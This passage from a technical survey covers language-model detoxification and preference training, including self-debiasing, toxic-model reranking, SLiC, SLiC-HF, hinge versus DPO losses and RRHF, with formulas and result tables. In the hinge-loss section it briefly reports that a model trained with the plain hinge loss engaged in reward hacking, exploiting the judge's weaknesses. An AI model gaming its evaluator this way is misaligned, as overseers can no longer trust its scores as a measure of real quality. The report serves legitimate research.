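Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, did without a second model. Their software runs the same model twice, once on the ordinary prompt $x$ and once on the prompt with a line in front of it, such as "The following text contains a threat". The extra line encourages the unwanted behaviour. For each possible next word $w$, the software compares the two probabilities:

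$$\Delta(w) = p(w \mid x) - p(w \mid \text{bad line} + x)$$

If $\Delta$ is zero or positive, the word keeps its weight. If $\Delta$ is negative, the software multiplies the word's probability by $e^{\lambda\Delta}$. It then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. With $\lambda = 10$, a word that the bad line makes more probable by 0.2 keeps 14 per cent of its weight, and a word that it makes more probable by 0.01 keeps 90 per cent. Schick and colleagues set a minimum of 0.01 for the multiplier.

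Schick and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) with 1,225 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 61 per cent to 46 per cent with $\lambda = 10$ and to 30 per cent with $\lambda = 100$. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 17.5 to 17.6 and 21.4 respectively. Crowdworkers also rated continuations of 100 of the prompts. With $\lambda = 100$, they rated 87 per cent fluent and 91 per cent coherent, compared with 83 and 86 per cent for the unmodified model. The study did not measure diversity.

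Self-debiasing needs no training, but it takes extra computation because the model has to process an additional prompt for each kind of bad text it should avoid. The main experiment covered six kinds at once.

### Reranking with a toxic model

The method that Shen and colleagues criticised comes from Xu, He and colleagues (2022), in *Leashing the Inner Demons*. It has four steps:

1. Feed toxic prompts to GPT-2 and collect what it writes, about 130,000 texts in all.
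2. Fine-tune GPT-2 Small on these texts, so that it becomes reliably toxic.
3. When GPT-2 Large writes, keep only its $k$ most probable next tokens.
4. Choose among those $k$ tokens with odds that depend on the toxic model, so that the tokens it likes least are the most likely to appear.

The formula for the last step includes a term for the main model's scores, but the researchers set its weight to zero to get the strongest effect. GPT-2 Large's scores therefore determine which tokens make the shortlist but don't affect the choice among them.

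The toy example shows how much this matters. In the table, all the methods use the same bad model except self-debiasing, which is assumed to get the same probabilities from its bad prompt.

| Next token | Main model | Bad model | Expert and anti-expert | Anti-expert only | Self-debiasing, λ = 10 | Toxic-model reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.49 |
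| Sydney | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Melbourne | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.49 |

Reranking is the most effective at suppressing "Sydney", but it makes "Melbourne" exactly as likely as "Canberra", because the bad model dislikes both equally.

### Checking the survey's two complaints

Shen and colleagues group this method with CRINGE and the ranking methods, but both of their criticisms apply only to the toxic model. They write that it takes more resources to "first train a toxic model and then purify it". They also point out that a model with a tendency towards toxicity isn't toxic all the time, so the method may remove harmless tokens and reduce quality and diversity.

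The toxic model stays toxic and steers a different model, which slows generation. The time per token rose from 0.043 to 0.061 seconds, or by about 40 per cent. Generating 5,000 toxic texts for training took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, so 130,000 would take around 300 hours. Canwen Xu and colleagues already had the texts from an earlier experiment in the same paper, and developers with a stock of labelled comments can skip this step. Liu and colleagues trained an anti-expert of the same small size in 18 minutes. Even training on about 650 toxic comments, which took three minutes, produced an anti-expert that noticeably reduced toxicity.

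The complaint about harmless tokens is a sound inference from the design. Toxic text consists mostly of ordinary words, and the toxic model also assigns those high probability, so reranking penalises them along with the insults. But Shen and colleagues offer no measurements to support the complaint, and the paper's own diversity figures are mostly evidence against it. Its diversity score averages the shares of distinct words and distinct word pairs.

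| Prompts and shortlist | Toxicity score, before → after | Diversity, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Story prompts, $k$ = 10 | 21.6 → 14.0 | 54.1 → 82.7 |
| Story prompts, $k$ = 40 | 20.9 → 14.0 | 68.0 → 77.2 |
| Toxic prompts, $k$ = 10 | 49.2 → 26.1 | 61.7 → 80.6 |
| Toxic prompts, $k$ = 40 | 47.0 → 24.2 | 73.2 → 70.9 |

Diversity fell in only one of the six settings tested, the last one shown here. The lack of a drop in the other five is weak evidence of good writing, because a method that ignores the main model's preferences within the shortlist will repeat itself less, as would one that picked from the shortlist at random. The researchers ran no human evaluation because they wanted to spare annotators the toxic text. One of the sample outputs they selected for the paper answers "I want you to hit me" with a rambling question about "deciding in such a way I should hit you". The paper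 therefore offers little support for the complaint about diversity, and the complaint about quality remains plausible but untested.

### Measured side effects

Two studies from 2021 looked for damage from detoxification more systematically. Neither tested the reranking method, but both covered several others.

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Albert Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification techniques to a medium-sized GPT-2. One trains the model further on harmless text. The other three act while the model generates text: PPLM adjusts the model's internal state with a toxicity classifier, GeDi steers it with a smaller language model, and filtering picks the least toxic of ten outputs. The paper then measured perplexity on harmless tweets. Some were in African-American English, some were the same messages in the English typical of white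 Americans, and others mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on white-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. For GeDi, the gap between the dialects grew as the steering got stronger. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting. Crowdworkers compared the detoxified models' continuations of 100 prompts with the original model's. They rated the continuations from every technique except further training as less fluent, and quality was consistently lower when the prompt was in African-American English.

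This comes from the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect often mistake it for rudeness, and many toxic comments name the minorities they attack. A model trained on these labels treats the dialect and the names as signs of toxicity. Canwen Xu's team found a similar pattern with reranking, which roughly halved the share of texts that mentioned a minority group. That share started below 0.2 per cent, so the result depends on very few texts.

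*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) tested three ways to make a 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic, separately and combined: filtering toxic documents out of the training data, filtering the model's outputs, and applying PPLM. The strictest training filter kept only 22 per cent of the documents, and the resulting model predicted text about as well as a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered data. The loss rose by 7 per cent on the least toxic documents and by 34 per cent on the most toxic. It also rose more for text about actresses than for text about actors, and more for African-American English than for white-aligned English.

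Readers' ratings for grammar, comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt stayed within 4 percentage points of the original model's. The automatic toxicity scores became misleading after strong detoxification. Human annotators judged most of the texts that the classifier still rated as very toxic to be harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30 per cent of the most strictly filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5. Welbl and colleagues therefore doubt that lowering the scores further would make models less toxic to people.

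Later work has found drawbacks to filters. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) benchmarked seven filtering strategies and found that they systematically disadvantaged women. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that models trained on some toxic text write more of it but are easier to detoxify afterwards, apparently because they represent toxicity more separately from other concepts. Too much toxic text may weaken this benefit.

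### Without a second generator

Methods that change the model's own weights avoid the slowdown during generation. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) also used toxic comments. It fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on them, calculated how each weight had changed, and subtracted those changes from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent, while perplexity rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Only one model has to run afterwards, as with CRINGE, SLiC and RRHF, though those three still need a source of bad or ranked answers.

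The problem of harmless words also affects this method. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that plain subtraction works poorly on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, because the changes that make the model toxic overlap with those that support other abilities. Isolating the toxic part solved this but required seven additional fine-tuned models. CRINGE has a similar problem, but its fading penalty and its training on good replies limit the damage, and toxic-model reranking has neither of these safeguards.

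Diversity can also fall without a second generator. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) used a toxic model only once, to write a small set of texts to which an ordinary GPT-2 assigns a much higher probability than its toxic counterpart does, and then fine-tuned other models on these texts. The table shows the results for Llama 2, with diversity again measured across 25 continuations of each prompt.

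| Method | Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 58% | 0.45 |
| Anti-expert during writing | 45% | 0.41 |
| Weight subtraction | 58% | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning, low learning rate | 55% | 0.42 |
| Fine-tuning, high learning rate | 29% | 0.27 |

Fine-tuning, which needs no second model at run time, reduced both diversity and toxicity the most. Part of the loss of diversity may be unrelated to negative data, since fine-tuning on ordinary GPT-2 text also lowered diversity to 0.42. To keep the anti-expert's text fluent, Lu and colleagues limited its steering strength, so the table does not compare the methods at equal toxicity.

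Preference training shows a similar loss of diversity. In *Learning Tractable Distributions of Language Model Continuations*, Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2025) report diversity scores for three-word runs from GPT-2 Large. The original model scored 0.86, DExperts and PPO both scored 0.84, and DPO scored 0.78. The PPO and DPO models were also less toxic than DExperts. The comparison draws on several experiments. *TRACE Back from the Future* (2025), an earlier paper with the same test set-up, took some of its baselines from previous work but used a new run for DPO. Neither paper tested CRINGE, SLiC or RRHF.

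Biased labels are the hardest problem to avoid because they enter before any method is chosen. Further training on harmless text and filtering the training data both produced the dialect gap without a second generator. Reward models can also pass on the bias. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found in *Rejected Dialects* that reward models agree with human preferences 4 per cent less often on African-American text than on white-aligned text, and that they frequently give the African-American text lower scores. A language model trained on reward models' rankings, as RRHF allows, could learn the same bias without any examples labelled toxic.

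## Calibrating the likelihood of whole answers: SLiC

In sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), the model writes several answers to each training prompt, and further training makes the better answers more likely than the worse ones. SLiC doesn't need a collection of toxic comments or other bad text.

### Two meanings of calibration

In SLiC, a model is well calibrated if its more likely answers are also its better ones, whatever their exact probabilities. Elsewhere in machine learning, a model is usually called well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, it should be right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident.

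A model can have one kind of calibration without the other. In *BRIO*, which introduced a summarisation method a few months before SLiC, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2022) point out that a model could have perfectly calibrated confidence by giving every token the same probability, but it would write nonsense. They measured both kinds and found that training on the order of answers also improved the calibration of confidence. BART, a widely used pretrained model, was 74 per cent confident in its words on average but right only 37 per cent of the time. After BRIO training, the figures were 67 and 43 per cent. "Right" here means agreeing with a reference summary, so neither kind of calibration shows whether a model's statements are true.

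### Evidence that ordinary training gets the order wrong

Yixin Liu and colleagues used BART to write several summaries of each news article in the CNN/Daily Mail dataset. They scored the summaries with ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a text shares with a human-written reference, and kept the best and the worst. The best summaries averaged 54 on ROUGE's single-word score and the worst averaged 33. Despite this large gap, BART gave the better summary the higher likelihood in only 54.8 per cent of cases, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

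Beam search also provides evidence on whether probability tracks quality. A wider beam tends to find more probable summaries, so it would improve the results if they were also better summaries. The table shows ROUGE scores for single words on the same news dataset.

| Beam width | BART | After BRIO training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44.3 | 47.8 |
| 10 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| 20 | 43.5 | 48.1 |
| 50 | 43.1 | 48.2 |
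| 100 | 42.8 | 48.2 |

Developers had long worked around the problem by keeping the beam narrow, dividing log likelihoods by length and blocking repeated phrases. When Zhao and colleagues turned off the length correction for an ordinary fine-tuned model, its score on the news dataset fell from 44.7 to 39.4.

BRIO tackles the cause with a ranking loss. The model writes a set of candidate summaries, and the software sorts them by ROUGE from best ($S_1$) to worst. The loss is

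$$\sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; f(S_j) - f(S_i) + (j-i)\lambda\big)$$

where $f$ is the log likelihood adjusted for length and $\lambda$ is the margin between neighbours. The first candidate must lead the second by $\lambda$ and the third by $2\lambda$, or the pair adds to the loss. Yixin Liu and colleagues combined this with the ordinary SFT loss. With the ranking loss alone, the model could still score summaries but could no longer write them.

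Comparing candidates can teach a model to avoid flaws in its reference summaries. Some of the references contain the words "click here", left over from web pages. BART copied the phrase into 96 of its 11,490 test summaries, but the BRIO model never used it, probably because candidates with the phrase rarely scored well. SFT alone can't teach this because it treats every word of a reference as correct.

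BRIO training raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 54.8 to 79.6 per cent. However, across 16 of the model's own candidates, the rank correlation between likelihood and quality rose only from 0.05 to 0.18, where 1 means perfect agreement, so likelihood was still a poor way to rank summaries of similar quality.

### How SLiC works

SLiC turns the same idea into a general third stage of training, after pretraining and fine-tuning:

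1. Fine-tune the model on reference texts in the usual way.
2. Have it write several candidates for each prompt in the training set.
3. Score each candidate by its similarity to the reference.
4. Continue training with a calibration loss on the candidates, plus a regulariser that keeps the model close to where it started.

All the candidates come from the fine-tuned model before calibration begins, so there is no sampling during training.

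For the third step, Zhao and colleagues compare the vectors that the model computes for each token, which depend on the surrounding text and the prompt. For every run of one, two, four or eight tokens in the candidate, they find the most similar run in the reference, then do the same in the other direction and combine the averages. This takes little computation and avoids training directly on ROUGE, the measure later used to evaluate the model. It worked about as well as ranking by ROUGE, while a version using vectors that ignore context achieved only half the gain.

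Zhao and colleagues tried four calibration losses. With $y_+$ for the candidate closer to the reference, $y_-$ for the other and $s$ for similarity, they are

$$
\begin{aligned}
L_{\text{rank}} &= \max\big(0,\; \beta - \log P(y_+ \mid x) + \log P(y_- \mid x)\big)\\
L_{\text{margin}} &= \max\big(0,\; \beta\,(s_+ - s_-) - \log P(y_+ \mid x) + \log P(y_- \mid x)\big)\\
L_{\text{list}} &= \sum_{i<j} \max\big(0,\; \beta\,(j-i) - \log P(y_i \mid x) + \log P(y_j \mid x)\big)\\
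L_{\text{reward}} &= -\sum_i s_i\, \frac{P(y_i \mid x)}{\sum_j P(y_j \mid x)}
\end{aligned}
$$

In the first three losses, $\beta$ sets the margin and is unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. The list-wise loss comes from BRIO but omits its length adjustment.

Suppose the better candidate has a log likelihood of −42 and the worse one −41.5. With a margin of 1, the rank loss is 1 + 42 − 41.5 = 1.5, because the better candidate trails by 0.5 and should lead by 1. If training moves them to −41 and −42, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. This is called a hinge loss because its graph is a straight slope that becomes flat at the margin.

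The next table applies all four losses to this pair, assuming similarities of 0.8 and 0.6 and, for the margin loss, a $\beta$ of 10. The last column gives the measured improvement in average ROUGE over the fine-tuned model, using a 500-million-parameter model on four summarisation datasets.

| Loss | Training target | Loss for this pair | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | A fixed lead for the better candidate | 1.5 | 4.27% |
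| Margin | A lead proportional to the gap in similarity | 2.5 | 3.63% |
| List-wise | A lead that grows with the gap in rank | 1.5 | 3.49% |
| Expected reward | The highest average similarity, weighted by likelihood | −0.68 | 3.47% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the order of the candidates matters more than how similar each one is to the reference. The four losses gave similar results, though, so the choice of loss matters much less than using a calibration loss at all.

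Most of the other choices mattered little too. The ordinary SFT loss and a KL penalty worked equally well as regularisers, and training without a regulariser kept about 85 per cent of the gain. This is surprising because BRIO's ranking loss did not work on its own. Beam search gave slightly better training candidates than two methods that produce more varied ones. Starting from the fine-tuned model with the best perplexity instead of the best ROUGE had a larger effect, increasing the gain from 3.96 to 4.93 per cent.

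### What calibration improved

Calibrated models kept improving as the number of candidates grew, and they no longer needed the length correction. Their outputs were also less repetitive. On a dataset of long Reddit posts, immediate repetitions appeared in 0.90 per cent of the fine-tuned model's summaries, 0.03 per cent of the calibrated model's and 0.09 per cent of the human references. As in the unlikelihood experiments, these figures measure repetition within a single output. Zhao and colleagues did not measure how much a calibrated model's answers to the same prompt differ.

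The benefit held across models from 50 million to 2 billion parameters, with no obvious sign of shrinking as the models got larger. A small calibrated model that generated more candidates could sometimes beat a larger one using the same amount of computation, although adding more helped less after about ten candidates.

With a 2-billion-parameter model, SLiC raised the ROUGE score for single words from 44.3 to 48.0 on CNN and Daily Mail articles and from 28.7 to 32.0 on Reddit posts, but only from 49.6 to 49.8 on BBC articles. BRIO had already reached 47.8 on the CNN and Daily Mail articles with a model about a sixth of the size, so SLiC's advantage there was small. SLiC's main contributions were a simpler recipe and evidence that it also worked on other tasks, such as writing questions and describing structured data.

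### SLiC-HF: human preferences instead of similarity

Similarity to a reference is useful only if the reference is good. Many reference summaries come from the web, and people often prefer the output of models trained with RLHF. For SLiC-HF, Zhao and colleagues therefore kept the rank loss and changed the way of deciding which answer is better. The full loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; \delta - \log P(y_w \mid x) + \log P(y_l \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log P(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

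where $y_w$ is the preferred answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\delta$ the margin, which was 1 in the experiments. The second term is ordinary SFT on a good text $y_{\text{ref}}$, with weight $\lambda$. It keeps the model from drifting without the frozen reference model that PPO and DPO need.

The experiments used Reddit posts with short summaries by their own writers, along with 64,000 human comparisons that OpenAI had collected for its own models in 2020. There are two versions of the method:

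- The direct version trains on the human comparisons as they stand. It is almost as simple as SFT, but other models wrote the summaries, and these may be unlike anything the model in training would write.
- The sample-and-rank version uses the human comparisons to train a separate ranking model. The fine-tuned model writes eight summaries of each post, and the ranking model runs a knockout tournament between them. Each of the seven matches yields a training pair.

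Zhao and colleagues also tried a reward model that scores one summary at a time. It matched human choices 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 73.2 per cent for the ranking model, which takes both summaries as input.

The language model had 770 million parameters and the ranking model had 11 billion. The win rate below is the share of posts for which the ranking model ranked the language model's summary above the human reference.

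| Training | Words per summary | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 44.96% |
| More SFT, on the preferred human-compared summaries | 31.2 | 51.65% |
| More SFT, on the best of eight samples | 28.3 | 65.43% |
| SLiC-HF, direct | 41.0 | 82.92% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with the reward model | 38.4 | 82.42% |
| SLiC-HF, sample-and-rank with the ranking model | 38.0 | 86.21% |

The third and last rows give the most informative comparison. Both methods start with eight samples from the same model and use the same judge, but SFT discards the losing samples while SLiC-HF trains on them. The difference of 21 percentage points is strong evidence that training on the worse answers helps, although the longer summaries may account for part of it.

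The win rates are biased towards sample-and-rank, because the ranking model that graded the results had also labelled the training pairs. The human ratings are better evidence. Raters compared the reference summaries of 100 posts with those of three models, and picked SLiC-HF 73 per cent of the time, the reference 13 per cent, and SFT and continued SFT 5 per cent each. They rated 96.6 per cent of SLiC-HF's summaries as factual, compared with 94 to 95 per cent of the others.

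Zhao and colleagues then compared SLiC-HF with summaries from OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter PPO model. Raters preferred SLiC-HF by 66 to 34 per cent. When SLiC-HF used the reward model instead of the ranking model, they preferred it by 56 to 44 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. SLiC-HF's language model was much smaller than OpenAI's, but the model that scored its summaries was larger, at 11 billion parameters against 6 billion. The two projects also started from different pretrained models, so the comparison shows that the whole SLiC-HF recipe can compete with PPO but provides little evidence about the loss on its own.

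Using a larger language model raised the win rate much more than sampling extra summaries. With 11 billion parameters, the win rate rose to 96.1 per cent, while sampling 64 summaries instead of 8 left the smaller model's win rate almost unchanged at 86.4 per cent.

### Longer summaries

SLiC-HF's summaries were also much longer, averaging between 37 and 41 words, compared with about 24 for SFT. In the direct version, length kept increasing throughout training, even though the loss fell as expected. The direct version's win rate of 82.92 per cent comes from a checkpoint (a saved copy from partway through training) chosen using the ranking model. Training to the end could produce a worse model.

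SLiC-HF's success against PPO was partly due to length, since its summaries averaged 37 words and PPO's averaged 33. When Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar relative length, the two methods performed about equally well. SLiC-HF still beat both the SFT and continued-SFT baselines in this comparison, so its gains over them did not come from length alone.

They suspect that the direct version is unstable because other models wrote its training summaries. The formula suggests how this could lengthen the output, although they did not test the explanation. Suppose every token has a log probability of about −1, and people preferred a 40-token summary to a 25-token one. The summaries then have log likelihoods of −40 and −25, and the loss is 16. If people had preferred the shorter summary, the loss would be zero from the start. Most of the training signal therefore comes from pairs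 in which people preferred the longer summary. Eight samples from one model probably differ less in length than summaries from many models, which would explain why sample-and-rank was more stable.

DPO compares each answer with the reference model, so it starts with the same loss for both of these pairs. But it also makes answers longer, an effect that *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found on two standard datasets across a range of settings. Adding a length term to the loss improved win rates by up to 15 to 20 per cent when the comparison controlled for length. Many researchers attribute the longer answers to the data, in which people tend to prefer length. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also attributes them to the loss, which raises the likelihood of long preferred answers more readily than that of short ones.

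The problem still occurs. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) reports that DPO lengthened a company chatbot's average answer on a Russian-language benchmark from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens. The developers eventually used reinforcement learning with a length penalty and a stronger pull towards the starting model, and the average fell to 1,220.

### The hinge loss compared with DPO

SLiC-HF differs from DPO in two main ways. It uses the likelihoods themselves rather than their change relative to a reference model, and it uses a hinge loss instead of DPO's smooth logistic loss.

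In *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), several of whom had worked on SLiC-HF, separated the two differences by adding a reference model to the hinge loss. They dropped SLiC-HF's SFT term, which had made no significant difference in their tests. The table shows how often Google's PaLM 2-L rated the trained model's output above the text used for SFT. "Human pairs" are existing human comparisons, and "own samples" are pairs that the fine-tuned model wrote and a ranking model labelled.

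| Loss | Summaries, human pairs | Summaries, own samples | Dialogue, human pairs | Dialogue, own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, no reference model | 60.5% | 67.3% | 15.7% | 30.7% |
| Hinge with reference model | 66.6% | 68.5% | 22.9% | 36.0% |
| Logistic with reference model | 67.7% | 69.0% | 24.0% | 39.6% |

On human pairs, adding the reference model improved results with the hinge loss by 6 to 7 points, while switching from the hinge to the logistic loss added only about 1. In dialogue, the source of the pairs had a larger effect than either change. The direct version of SLiC, which had looked nearly as good as sample-and-rank in the original paper, was clearly worse here on both tasks.

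Tianqi Liu and colleagues say that the plain hinge loss led to reward hacking on the summaries, meaning the model learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. With human pairs, the ranking model scored it above DPO, by 86.9 to 84.4 per cent, while PaLM 2-L scored it well below. But a second, larger reward model also scored the plain hinge above DPO, and human raters did not assess that version. They found no clear difference in quality between the hinge with a reference model and the logistic loss.

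The two curves differ most after the model has learned a pair. Let $\Delta$ be the lead that the preferred answer has gained since the start of training. The hinge with a reference model is $\max(0, 1 - \beta\Delta)$. With DPO's $\beta$ at 0.1, its gradient stays at full strength until the lead reaches 10 units, then drops to zero. DPO's gradient falls from 50 per cent of full strength at the start to 27 per cent at 10 units and 5 per cent at 30, but never reaches zero. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) note in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that if a model can separate the preferred answers from the rejected ones perfectly, the logistic loss keeps widening the gap without limit. The hinge should therefore hold the model closer to its starting point.

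When Tang and colleagues trained summarisation models with both losses and several others, each loss worked best at a different $\beta$, but peak performance was similar. An 11-billion-parameter model judged the results. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) compared the two losses on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. With either loss, quality rose at first and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. When $\beta$ was small, and the restraint therefore weak, most runs peaked within the first quarter of the data. Quality held up better with IPO, a squared loss that also penalises a lead that is too large. The hinge loss may stop too late to help when $\beta$ is small, because the lead must first reach $1/\beta$, which is 100 units at a $\beta$ of 0.01.

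The hinge loss has one theoretical advantage over DPO. *Cal-DPO* (2024) points out that it requires only a label for which answer won, whereas DPO's derivation assumes that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) treats DPO as a smoothed hinge loss whose margin is the reference model's log-likelihood of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. This margin is negative when the reference model favours the rejected answer, so DPO's loss can be low even when the trained model still gives that answer the higher likelihood. A hinge loss on the likelihoods alone, as in SLiC-HF, does not allow this.

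Tang and colleagues and Rafailov and colleagues both use the name SLiC for the hinge loss with a reference model and no SFT term, so their results are good evidence about the shape of the loss but only indirect evidence about SLiC-HF as Zhao and colleagues designed it.

### The hinge loss in 2025 and 2026

The original SLiC-HF is now used mainly as a baseline, usually a weak one. In *RePO*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) tuned it alongside newer methods, including SimPO, which uses a logistic loss on the average log probability per token and needs no reference model. RePO keeps SimPO's average but uses a hinge loss, as SLiC-HF does, without an SFT term. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark judged by a language model.

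| Method | Llama 3, 8B | Llama 3, 8B, better-ranked data | Mistral, 7B | Gemma 2, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 24.0% | 24.0% | 19.0% | 48.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 26.9% | 33.9% | 24.1% | 65.1% |
| DPO | 40.2% | 48.2% | 20.3% | 70.4% |
| SimPO | 43.8% | 55.6% | 30.2% | 72.4% |
| RePO | 46.7% | 57.7% | 30.4% | 73.6% |

SLiC-HF beat DPO only on Mistral. The hinge can't be the reason for its poor results elsewhere, since RePO also uses one and came first in every column. The two methods otherwise differ only in that SLiC-HF has an SFT term and doesn't average over length. The lack of averaging looks like the more likely cause, given how strongly length affects the plain sum.

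Wu and colleagues also measured how many pairs the hinge leaves out. Between steps 200 and 400 of a 467-step run, the share of pairs past the margin, which no longer affect the model, rose from 48 to 58 per cent. A moderate margin performed best. A larger one kept more pairs active and widened the gaps between answers, but the answers got worse.

*Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the same property to estimate which training pairs are worth keeping. For a hinge loss, a pair past the margin has exactly zero influence.

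*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents the hinge as a simple and "surprisingly competitive" alternative to DPO, available through a single setting in TRL, a popular open-source training library. That setting includes a reference model, so it implements the later variant and lacks the memory savings that SLiC-HF was designed to provide.

*BRIDO* (2025) uses BRIO's list-wise loss to reduce made-up claims in summaries. It ranks candidates by how similar they are to one another, on the assumption that an invented detail will appear in only a few of them. Training a model to favour the candidates most like the others could also make its summaries more alike.

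*Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) writes SLiC-HF and RRHF as one formula, a hinge loss on the gap between the log likelihoods of the preferred and rejected answers, plus SFT on the preferred answer. RRHF sets the margin to zero, so the better answer has to be more likely than the worse one, but by any amount.

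## Learning from ranked candidate answers: RRHF and its successors

RRHF, short for "Rank Responses to align Human Feedback", takes its ranking loss from BRIO. Yuan and colleagues applied the loss to lists that could mix answers from the model itself, stronger models such as ChatGPT, and human writers.

### How RRHF works

1. Collect several answers to each prompt. In most of the experiments there were six: four from the model before training and two from the dataset, one of which people had preferred to the other.
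2. Score each answer with a reward model, or ask people to rank them.
3. Compute the average log likelihood per token that the model gives each answer. For answer $y_i$ with $|y_i|$ tokens, this is
$$p_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_t \log P(y_{i,t} \mid x, y_{i,<t})$$
4. Penalise every pair in which the answer with the lower reward $r$ has the higher average:
$$L_{\text{rank}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$
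5. Add an SFT loss on the answer with the highest reward, $L_{\text{ft}} = -\sum_t \log P(y_{\text{best},t} \mid x, y_{\text{best},<t})$. The total loss is the plain sum of the two.

Averaging over tokens removes the disadvantage that long answers have in SLiC-HF. Yuan and colleagues left out the margin because they got good results without it and tuning it takes time.

Suppose a prompt asks why Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the list holds three answers.

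| Answer | Reward | Average log likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Full | 0.9 | −0.8 |
| Vague | 0.5 | −0.7 |

The full and vague answers are both more likely than the evasive one, as they should be, so those two pairs add nothing to the loss. But the vague answer scores 0.1 higher than the full one, so the ranking loss is 0.1. If the full answer has 20 tokens, its total log likelihood is 20 × −0.8 = −16, and the SFT loss is 16.

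### What the small ranking loss can do

The SFT loss is 160 times as large as the ranking loss, but its gradient with respect to the log probability of each token in the full answer is 20 times as large, and training depends on the gradient. Raising one token's log probability by a small amount lowers the SFT loss by the same amount and the ranking loss by a twentieth of it. The gradient ratio grows with the answer's length.

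The SFT term doesn't directly affect the probability of the vague answer, so only the ranking loss lowers it. In RRHF, the SFT term largely determines which answer the model copies, and the ranking loss makes the model less likely to write answers it had ranked too high. Once the model ranks the full answer above the vague one, only the SFT term continues to train it.

This balance depends on whether the code sums or averages the SFT loss over the tokens. The printed formula sums it, but SFT software commonly averages it, and Yuan and colleagues built RRHF by adding about 30 lines to an existing SFT script. With averaging, the SFT loss in the example would be 0.8, and both terms would affect the full answer equally strongly. Anyone who reimplements the method has to settle this before setting the weights of the two losses. Yuan and colleagues tried multiplying the ranking loss by 10 and by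 100, and both made the results worse.

### RRHF and PPO on the same data

The main experiments used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which contains conversations in which people chose the better of two replies from an assistant. A public reward model, trained on the same dataset, scored RRHF's candidates, supplied the rewards for PPO and graded the results. Its scores are mostly negative, and higher is better. The experiments also used GPT-2 to measure perplexity. Most runs started from Alpaca, a version of Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

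| Replies | Reward | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred replies in the dataset | −1.24 | 21.5 |
| Alpaca before training | −1.18 | 14.3 |
| Alpaca, best of four samples | −0.97 | – |
| PPO | −1.03 | 13.8 |
| RRHF, candidates from diverse beam search | −1.03 | 14.8 |
| RRHF, candidates from random sampling | −0.96 | 14.4 |
| RRHF, candidates from ordinary beam search | −1.03 | 14.4 |
| The same without the ranking loss | −1.14 | 14.7 |

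Diverse beam search is beam search that penalises candidates for resembling one another. RRHF matched PPO when it used these candidates, and did slightly better when it used candidates sampled randomly with the same settings as PPO.

The last two rows show the effect of the ranking loss. SFT on the best candidate alone raised Alpaca's reward by 0.04, and adding the ranking loss raised it by another 0.11. The ranking loss therefore produced almost three quarters of the gain, even though it looked negligible in the example. Three runs with diverse beam search differed from one another by at most 0.04, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the 0.11 increase.

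People saw little difference between RRHF and PPO. In 100 comparisons, they preferred RRHF 27 times and PPO 25 times, and called 48 a tie. A gap of two is too small to show that either method is better, although the paper describes the result as RRHF outperforming PPO. RRHF won 59 comparisons against the preferred replies in the dataset and lost 11. PPO might also have done better with more tuning, since its settings came from a public recipe for a different model with 6 billion parameters.

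RRHF's lead over PPO was clearer when training started from plain LLaMA, which had not been trained to follow instructions. PPO raised LLaMA's reward from −1.89 to −1.62, and RRHF raised it to −1.34. The candidates probably explain this more than the loss does. LLaMA's own replies were poor, and PPO trained only on those, while RRHF could also use the two replies in the dataset. RRHF trained on those two alone reached −1.31. Its perplexity was 18, compared with 67 when LLaMA's diverse samples were included.

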